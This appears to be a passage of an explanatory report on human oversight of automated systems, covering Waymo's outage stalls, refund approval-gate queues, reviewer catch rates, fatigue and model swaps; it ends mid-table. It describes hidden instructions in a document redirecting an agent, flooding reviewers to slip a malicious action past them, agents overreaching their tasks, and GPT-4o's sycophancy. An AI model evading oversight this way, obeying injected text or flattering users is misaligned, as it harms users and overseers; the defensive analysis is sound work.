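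Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but by Waymo's figures that is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

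The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, so the gate did not stop the whole fleet. But a fairly small number of stationary cars did serious harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, which helped delay the people trying to clear the cars that were waiting for confirmation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency management director told a hearing that her department had called the line 31 times and that one of her staff was on hold for 53 minutes.

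A shortage of remote staff may not be the whole explanation. LightSource quotes a Waymo spokesperson who also blamed the power cut's effect on local connectivity. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's timeline supports his view. The cars waited for confirmation as designed, and the company kept the service running for almost an hour after the surge began.

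Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Nobody outside Waymo can work out how overloaded the agents were, because that also depends on the number of requests and the time each one takes. All seven companies that Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

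### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out to inform the cars there. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management said that cars informed of a regional outage don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights, so that it can react sooner.

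Removing the confirmation request is a good fix if staff almost always approved the crossing. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals well. But some of those crossings may have followed a confirmation. Without knowing how often staff refused, outsiders can't judge how much protection the company has given up.

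The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules require calls from first responders to be answered within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They also let emergency officials issue electronic instructions that close an area to the vehicles. Digital Policy Alert reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. The 30-second limit should prevent another 53-minute hold, but it doesn't cover the cars' own requests for confirmation.

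Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to go further and require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The incident shows the limit of preparing for one kind of emergency, because a setting for dark traffic lights doesn't help a car in a flood. It doesn't show that remote staff were overloaded again.

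### When every request comes at once

Large teams normally cope well with random bursts. Suppose ten retailers, each with three reviewers and 84 escalations an hour, pool their staff. Everyone is as busy as before, but the average wait falls from 8.8 minutes to about 37 seconds because a burst at one retailer usually coincides with a quiet spell at another.

Pooling loses this advantage when one event affects all the retailers at once. If a courier strike makes claims look unusual everywhere and raises each retailer's escalations to 120 an hour, the pooled team receives 1,200 requests an hour but can handle only 900. Its backlog grows by 300 an hour, the same as the total growth of the ten backlogs if each retailer had its own team.

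The same event can also take reviewers away from the queue. On the day of the power cut, Waymo had to deal with emergency services, retrieve stranded cars and handle power failures at its own facilities. An operator that staffs for an average day will therefore have too few reviewers when the most questions arrive.

The delay also continues after a surge in escalations ends. If one retailer with three reviewers receives 120 escalations an hour for four hours, 120 claims are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits 80 minutes. After escalations return to 60 an hour, the reviewers need another four hours to clear the backlog.

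A car that waits at a junction holds up the cars behind it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then have to free one particular car before the others can move, so they can waste time by answering requests in the order they arrive.

When a single disturbance affects many requests, they often need the same decision, so one decision can settle them all. Waymo does this when it marks a blackout region. During the courier strike, a supervisor could look at a few of the late-parcel claims and write a temporary allow rule for the rest. If that removed 60 of the 120 escalations an hour, the average wait would return to 53 seconds once the reviewers had cleared the backlog. A wrong decision would affect every claim the rule covers, so the rule should have a spending limit and an expiry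 time.

The supervisor also needs to notice the surge early. Three reviewers can handle at most 90 claims an hour, so an alert set at 90 would come when the queue was already long. An alert at 75 leaves time to write the rule or call in a fourth reviewer. If neither is enough, the retailer has to slow the flow of new claims to the gate, for example by asking customers with less urgent claims to come back the next day.

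## How well human reviewers catch errors

Even if the retailer hires enough reviewers to keep the queue short, an approval gate helps only if they refuse the bad claims. The argument for a gate has four premises:

1. The reviewer sees what matters about the action.
2. The reviewer has time to judge it.
3. The reviewer judges better than the system does.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.

If one of them fails, the gate delays actions without making them much safer. Recent experiments give reason to doubt the first three, and the evidence on the fourth is limited.

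### Seeing what matters

An approval prompt typically shows the agent's next command, which can reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle people's files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Sometimes even a full description of the next step is not enough for a reviewer to catch an error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so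 the request itself gives no reason to refuse.

The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers in four groups of 20. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
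| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last version added no facts to the log, but it stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Reviewers who read this statement approved fewer unsafe requests than those who had only the log. After statistical adjustment, though, the true effect could range from a drop of about 20 percentage points in unsafe approvals to a rise of 4, so the study doesn't establish that the statement helped. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

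The reliability of a consequence statement also depends on the monitor that produces it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so reviewers would get no warning about the rest.

Better-informed reviewers were also more likely to refuse harmless requests. If the retailer's 60 escalated claims an hour were all honest, reviewers with the last group's refusal rate would turn away eight or nine customers an hour, compared with five for the first group. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), as cited by Hossain and colleagues, an interface design that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

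### Having time to judge

Reviewers who had the log took more than twice as long as those who had only a short description. At the median times, 100 requests would take 64 minutes with the log and 27 minutes without it. If a fuller display doubled the retailer's review time from two minutes to four, three reviewers could handle only 45 of the 60 claims that arrive each hour. The retailer would have to escalate fewer claims or hire more reviewers.

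A driver has only seconds to take over from an automated car. Researchers have studied this handover for much longer than they have studied human approval of AI agents' actions. They usually measure *takeover time*, the time from the car's takeover request until the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies. They found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert used sound or vibration. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. Those who had already been through one takeover in the experiment also responded faster, which is a reason to give people practice.

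*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from automation. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond quickly but a minority take much longer, so a deadline based on the average gives the slow drivers too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions come from these extreme cases. They also point out that the analysis, which covered 129 studies, measured how fast drivers took over, not how well.

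After responding to a takeover request, drivers still have to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, which covered 540 takeovers, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting.

Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when the warning comes far too early, partly because they may mistake it for a false alarm.

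These times don't apply to refunds, which can wait while someone reads the claim. But refund reviewers probably vary a great deal too, so the retailer should base any time limit on its slower reviewers and the difficult claims.

### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may be clicking without reading, but the rates alone don't show this.

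The approval rate alone doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 3 of every 100 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses only those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses three requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the bad ones.

Most approval requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. This figure is only a rough guide, because Claude classified the actions and they weren't the ones that Claude Code users had to approve.

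Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but users also have more to disagree with in a plan, including matters of taste.

The permission settings people use are better evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which someone who gets too many requests stops examining them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. In 80 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

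Some of these users may be supervising in another way. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, they also interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. But some interruptions aren't about faults. For example, in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

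*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, found that those who watch and interrupt also review approval requests less closely. This is reasonable for actions they can undo. But an irreversible action may finish before the person reacts, and 0.8% of a million actions is still about 8,000.

### Judging better than the system

To find out how many bad requests people catch, researchers have to include some they know are bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

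The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a language-model classifier checks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a hurried reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and someone protecting their own database might read more carefully.

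Real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm. There is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss most dangerous commands, but it doesn't show that a careful expert would do worse than a classifier. According to Anthropic's earlier article, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In the same article, Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

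People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

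Part of the gap may come from how often people saw a bad request. Yan's participants saw one 7 times in 18 and Hossain's half the time, while Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. Reviewers of a real system would seldom see one, so the two academic studies probably overstate how well people would do at work. But Yan's result may understate how attentive participants were, because people sometimes like an action that nobody asked for. Of 34 participants who reviewed each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a failure to block.

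Rare errors also encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into people who monitor reliable machines, who tend to become slow and disengaged and start to approve by reflex. Reviewers of a more reliable refund system could therefore be less attentive and less likely to notice when it failed.

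The value of the retailer's gate depends heavily on which catch rate is more accurate. The 4% threshold for a gate with perfect sorting applies only if reviewers refuse every bad claim. If they catch 60%, the gate prevents $1,800 of the $3,000 loss and the threshold rises to about 7%. If they catch 13.6%, it prevents only $408 and the threshold rises to 29%.

### Being free to refuse

The experiments provide little evidence about how pressure to approve affects reviewers. Yan's and Hossain's participants supervised made-up tasks, so refusing an action didn't delay anyone's work. In a real company, someone may be waiting for the action, and the reviewer may have to justify the delay.

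The retailer can create this pressure by accident if it rates reviewers by the number of claims they finish and requires a written reason only for refusals, because approving then becomes the easier way to meet the target. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell. It recommends that managers count supervision as work and leave time for it.

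Asking reviewers whether they feel in control won't reveal whether they are missing errors. Yan compared three methods of giving permission, and participants reported high control under all three, although one method blocked far fewer unwanted actions.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explored this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding-agent actions chosen to include many difficult cases. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A program called a *guard* scored each action's risk using fixed rules and a language model, then sent actions above a threshold to a reviewer and let the others through.

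Turan first examined whether reviewers would agree about risk. The three reviewers were not people but a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance-minded person. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three personas scored 0.52, which is moderate. The pragmatic persona rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one rated 45 safe. Because Turan instructed the personas to have different attitudes, the score is weak evidence of how far human reviewers would agree. The disagreement does show that a catch rate depends on whose judgement defines an error.

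To simulate fatigue, Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a fixed capacity. Each further review then lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews, the chance would be 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
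|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating every request is worse because harmless requests use up the attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. The simulation doesn't test whether people actually tire this way.

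In Anthropic's test of 1,053 people, participants refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea of fatigue, but unless Anthropic placed the dangerous commands at random, the drop may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The low starting rate is a bigger problem for Turan's model, which assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If fresh reviewers miss five in six dangerous commands, giving them fewer requests can't fix most of the problem.

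Whether the retailer should escalate more claims depends on a simple product:

bad claims stopped = bad claims escalated × share that reviewers catch.

Sending reviewers more claims can reduce the number of bad ones they stop. Suppose the gate sends them 60 claims, 30 of them bad, and they catch 60% of the bad ones, or 18. If the gate sends 120 claims instead, 36 may be bad, but if the extra work lowers the catch rate to 40%, the reviewers stop only about 14.

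An attacker could exploit fatigue by flooding reviewers with requests to wear them down, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on the same assumed curve.

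### Asking fewer questions

Letting a program handle the harmless requests saved participants time in one version of Yan's experiment, but it did not help them catch more errors. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly fewer than participants who judged every action. They spent an average of 120 seconds on permissions instead of 142, but showed no sign of using the saved time to judge more carefully. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the benefit might appear only over a longer day.

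Participants in a third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they chose whether the agent should always go ahead, always ask or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions overall. Rules reduce the burden on reviewers only if people are willing to make some decisions in advance.

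Claude Code's auto mode usually doesn't ask the user for approval. A fast filter checks the riskier actions, and a slower check reconsiders those it flags. The slower check reduces the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raises the share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses from 6.6% to 17% in Anthropic's small set of real cases. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user has good reason to pay attention, but dangerous actions that the checks miss go ahead without human review.

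### Testing the reviewers

The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting bad claims among the real ones. Hsu and colleagues propose this for financial companies. The software would occasionally insert an incorrect action, record whether the reviewer catches it, and block it if the reviewer approves it. They also recommend checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the company should classify the agent as one that acts without approval of each step, even if its settings require that approval.

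This proposal is untested, but a week's results would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% of planted claims from one who catches 14%. With 60 escalations an hour, each of the retailer's three reviewers handles about 800 claims in a 40-hour week. If one in 50 is planted, each reviewer gets about 16 tests. The better reviewer would catch about ten and the worse one about two. The planted claims have to resemble real faults, or reviewers may learn to recognise them.

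Planted claims might also keep reviewers alert by making bad claims less rare. Drivers responded faster if they had taken over control before, which gives this idea some indirect support, though the two tasks are very different.

### Choosing what to send to a person

*Learning to defer* uses records of past decisions to choose which cases a person should review. A program estimates how likely the system and the reviewer each are to be wrong on each new case. It then escalates the cases where review should reduce expected loss the most, up to the number reviewers can handle.

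This can rank claims differently from a plain risk score. Suppose the retailer also pays some $5,000 claims, and reviewers catch 60% of bad claims. A $5,000 claim with a 2% chance of being bad has an expected loss of $100, so reviewing it saves $60 on average. A $50 claim with a 40% chance of being bad has an expected loss of $20, so reviewing it saves $12 on average. The larger claim should be reviewed first, even though it is much less likely to be bad.

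Turan describes two methods that account for reviewers' limits. DeCCaF, from 2024, gives different errors different weights and limits each expert's workload, but assumes that an expert's error rate stays constant. FALCON, from 2026, accounts for experts becoming less accurate as they tire. To apply it to an approval gate, an operator would need to know how quickly reviewers of agents' actions tire, and Turan knows of no study that has measured this. The retailer could get a first estimate by planting claims at different points in a shift.

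The method also needs a reliable record of which past decisions were wrong. The retailer can often find out later whether a refund claim was false, but it may remain a matter of opinion whether a coding agent should have deleted an old branch. A program trained on one reviewer's answers to such questions would learn that person's tolerance for risk.

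## Replacing the running instance with another

Reviewers at an approval gate stop bad claims one at a time, but the faulty system keeps producing them. The retailer can instead use an instance swap, which hands the live work to another *instance*, a running copy of the refund system with its own memory, context and open tasks. At ten claims a minute, a two-minute switchover delays 20 claims and costs $40, compared with $1,200 for an hour's full stop, but that $40 is wasted if the replacement has the same fault.

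### Four kinds of replacement

The retailer can start a fresh copy of the same model, go back to an earlier version, bring in a different model, or hand the work to a parallel copy it keeps running as a backup. Which one helps depends on where the fault is, which may be the context (the instructions, messages and documents the model is working from), a recent update, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), or the hardware.

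| Replacement | Corrupted context | Bad update | Flaw in the weights | Hardware failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the same model | Gone, if the copy starts with a clean context | Stays | Stays | Gone, if the copy runs on another machine |
| Earlier version | Gone, if it starts with a clean context | Gone | Gone only if the update introduced it | Gone, if it runs on another machine |
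| Different model | Gone, if it starts with a clean context | Gone, unless the update changed the surrounding software | Often gone, but models share some errors | Gone, if it runs on another machine |
| Parallel copy of the same model | Stays, if the copy has read the same inputs | Stays, if both copies have the update | Stays | Gone, if it runs on another machine, with the shortest delay |

Returning to an earlier version also brings back any problems the update had solved. Swapping instances does not help when the fault lies outside the instance, for example in a price list that every instance reads.

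At first the supervisor usually doesn't know the cause, but a swap is cheap enough to try on a guess. It prevents a loss only if the fault is real and the replacement is free of it, so the cost-loss rule becomes

p × q > C / L,

where p is the probability that the fault is real and q is the probability that the swap removes it. With a cost of $40 and an hourly loss of $3,000, the product has to exceed about 1.3%. An alarm with a 16% chance of being real, and a one-in-four chance that a fresh copy would cure the fault, give 4%, which is enough. The main danger of a failed swap is that staff assume it worked and stop looking for the cause.

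### The switchover step by step

A planned swap of the refund system would go like this:

1. Start the replacement from a configuration that staff have checked, with credentials of its own.
2. Test it on copied traffic, which means live claims that it decides without paying anyone.
3. Stop sending new claims to the old instance and hold them in a queue.
4. Let the old instance finish its open claims, or transfer them.
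5. Withdraw the old instance's credentials.
6. Send the queue and all new claims to the replacement.
7. Keep a way back by saving the old instance's memory and keeping its version ready to run.

The two-minute delay falls between the third and sixth steps. The retailer could avoid it by sending new claims to the replacement immediately, while the old instance finishes its work. Both instances could then be making payments, so the software would need a record of which instance owns each claim. If the old instance is doing serious damage, the retailer should withdraw that instance's credentials before transferring its open claims.

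The swap costs $40 if the replacement handles new claims before the waiting ones. With 20% spare capacity, it needs ten minutes to clear the 20 waiting claims. If it takes the oldest claims first, the 100 that arrive in those ten minutes are also late, and the swap costs $240.

Preparing the replacement can cost more than switching to it. Suppose starting and testing it takes 15 minutes. If the faulty instance keeps deciding claims in the meantime, it loses the retailer another $750. If the retailer's fixed rules take over, they hold back 45 claims, which costs $90.

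A parallel copy avoids most of this preparation, but the retailer has to pay for it all the time. With one fault in every 1,000 hours, saving $750 per fault is worth 75 cents an hour. A retailer with a good fallback saves only $90 per fault, or 9 cents an hour, so it has little reason to keep a parallel copy. The case for a copy is much stronger when a service can't wait 15 minutes and has no fallback.

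### Testing on copied traffic

In 15 minutes, 150 claims arrive. The faulty system wrongly approves about 15, which a healthy replacement should refuse, so staff will have about 15 disagreements to read. At two minutes a claim, three reviewers can do this in ten minutes. If the two instances agree on every claim, either nothing was wrong or the replacement has the same fault, and there is no reason to swap in either case.

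The replacement needs a dummy payment tool during the test, or it will pay every approved claim a second time. This makes the test less informative for longer tasks, in which the next step depends on a real reply. Staff should compare final decisions instead of the steps that led to them, because models often take different steps. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a newer model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs.

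New claims arrive without any history, but after a swap the replacement may also have to continue conversations that another model began. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a second test before an upgrade or a change of provider. The operator replays the start of past conversations and lets the candidate model write the next reply.

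### What a language-model agent holds

A model's weights stay the same while it works, so whatever distinguishes one running agent from another is in its state. The state includes tool results and the conversation, which contains the agent's instructions and earlier replies. It also includes open tasks, such as a payment the bank hasn't confirmed, and a large store of cached computation.

This store is the *key-value cache*. For every token it has processed, the model keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. The cache takes up

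2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

for each token. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that is 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens has a cache of about one gigabyte. The conversation itself is tiny by comparison. *ServerlessLLM* (2024), a system for running models on shared servers, therefore sends only the tokens to the new server and recomputes the cache there.

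Whether recomputing the cache is faster than copying it depends on the connection. In *Pallas*, Ding, Liu and Xu (2026) studied models that run next to mobile-phone masts and have to follow a user from one mast to the next. For Qwen3-32B and 4,000 tokens, copying the cache over a 300-megabit link took 29 seconds and recomputing it took 2.1 seconds. Inside a data centre, a 100-gigabit link could carry the same cache in about a tenth of a second. *Mell* (2025) therefore chooses between the two methods for each request, depending on whether computing power or network capacity is scarcer.

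Most of the pause is avoidable if the old server is still working. The cache only grows at its end, so *Llumnix* (2024) copies the existing part while the model continues to write, and stops the model only to copy the last small piece. With Pallas, the new server recomputes the older part of the cache before the expected switch, while the old server keeps answering the user and sends over the cache for each new token. In tests with three models, this made the average interruption between 2.3 and 90 times shorter than with methods that began after the switch.

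Ding and colleagues rely on predicting when the switch will happen. A planned swap is known in advance, but a sudden hardware failure isn't, and it may also destroy the cache. The new server then has to recompute the cache from a saved copy of the conversation. A two-second delay for this hardly matters when handling refunds, but it would matter in a spoken conversation.

Live migration is useful when a machine is failing. It can't fix a corrupted context, because it copies the agent's state exactly, including anything misleading the agent has read.

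A different model can't use the cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each Claude model has its own cache, so switching models means recomputing the entire request. Recorded reasoning may also be lost. Anthropic's *Release notes* explain that a conversation moving to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other models, while one moving from Fable 5.2 to any other model loses the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced. If an operator goes back to an earlier version in an emergency, that version will therefore have the replaced model's output but may not have the reasoning behind it.

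### Changing models in the middle of a task

Khraishi and colleagues measured what happens when one model continues another's conversation. They used nine models, and in each test one model wrote every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. One set of 200 conversations tested whether the models could follow instructions that accumulated over three turns. The second model's success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it wrote the whole conversation itself.

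The largest rise came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started and the much weaker GPT-5-nano finished, probably because the weaker model continued a format that already met the instructions. About a quarter of the switches between different models had a statistically significant effect, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. The effect depended on the pair and on which model went first, so an operator can't predict it from how well each model performs alone.

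In longer tasks, the new model takes over more from the old one. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched coding agents between a weaker and a stronger model partway through a task, using one pair from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The new model always received the files as the old one had left them, but the researchers varied how much of the history it received. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the two models the agent closed, with 0% equal to the weaker model working alone and 100% equal to the stronger one.

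| What the new model received besides the files | Weaker to stronger: Anthropic | Weaker to stronger: OpenAI | Stronger to weaker: Anthropic | Stronger to weaker: OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| A summary by the old model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| A summary that it wrote itself | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No history | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Strong models taking over from weak ones did better without the earlier model's history, while weak models taking over from strong ones did worse without it. For the Anthropic pair, discarding the weak model's work and starting again with the stronger model would have cost $0.90 a task, including the abandoned work, and solved 79% of tasks. Continuing from the full history cost $1.61 a task and solved 69%. Ganz and colleagues calculated the result for starting again from separate runs, and they ran each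 task only once in each condition, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) found that a successor agent benefits from a record of the earlier work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and let another agent finish. When both agents used the same Qwen model, the successor needed a median of 99 steps and solved 46% of the tasks with the files alone, compared with 41 steps and 53% with the full record. Two other successor models also needed fewer steps when they had some history.

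The two studies are compatible if the value of a history depends on which model wrote it. KC and Budathoki's models were all of similar size, so the successor inherited work about as good as its own, whereas the stronger models in Ganz and colleagues' tests inherited work worse than their own. An operator who replaces an instance because it is making mistakes is closer to the second situation and has more reason not to give the replacement the history.

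### An agent misled by a document

The choice is hardest when the fault is in the context. Suppose a customer submits a claim with a forged notice stating that the retailer is refunding a certain kettle without requiring its return. The refund system keeps the notice in its context and starts approving kettle claims from people who have sent nothing back. It is also waiting for receipts it requested from 30 other customers.

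A replacement that receives the whole context will also read the notice. One that starts with an empty context won't, but it also won't know about the 30 customers, so it may ask them again or refuse their claims because it finds no receipt.

Deleting the notice from the history isn't enough, because the approvals that followed from it remain. Khraishi and colleagues found signs of this problem in a second test, in which models answered a series of questions about a passage of text. The new model could always check the passage, which stayed in the context, but it sometimes stayed consistent with the old model's answers instead. The worst switch lowered the score for the final answer by about 4 points out of 100. That effect is small, but the old answers were ordinary mistakes, and a forger would try to write something more persuasive.

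Deletion can also cause technical errors. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that editing an earlier message invalidates the model's later reasoning. For some accounts, Anthropic then returns an error unless the developer chooses to continue without that reasoning. In the kettle case, losing the reasoning would help, since the model may have relied on the notice, but the written replies and tool results would remain.

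The retailer could instead restore a checkpoint from before the notice arrived. This removes everything that followed from the notice, if staff know which document caused the problem and when the system first read it. It also removes any sound work done since the checkpoint. Staff have to use the bank's records to add the payments made after the checkpoint to the restored state, or the replacement may make them again.

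Giving the replacement a summary can make the fault harder to find. The misled instance might write that kettle refunds need no return without mentioning the forged notice that said so, and the replacement would then have no chance to question the notice. If the replacement writes the summary itself, it has to read the notice first. A summary may also leave out an important instruction, such as not to pay a particular customer until a parcel arrives.

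The safest partial transfer contains only facts that someone can check outside the old instance. For each open claim, these would be the claim number, the amount, the messages already sent and the payment status at the bank. KC and Budathoki tested structured notes that partly meet this standard. Software filled in some fields from the logs, such as which files had changed, and the outgoing agent filled in the rest. The successor received the notes as historical evidence, with instructions to check them against the files. If the old instance is suspect, the retailer should leave out any fields the agent would write and let the replacement decide the 30 claims afresh.

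Even facts passed to a replacement can carry over damage from the first instance. At 10 of KC and Budathoki's 181 interruption points, the first agent's edits had already broken something that used to work, and every successor inherited the broken files. The retailer has to check any notes or rules the misled system saved outside its context. It also has to remove the forged notice from the claim file, or the replacement will read it when it opens the claim.

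None of these experiments used a planted false document, so they did not measure how often a replacement would accept one as real. The retailer can limit the problem in advance by giving each claim its own context. A forged notice could then mislead the system about only one claim, and staff could discard that claim's context without losing any other work.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

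OpenAI replaced a model with its earlier version on a very large scale in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
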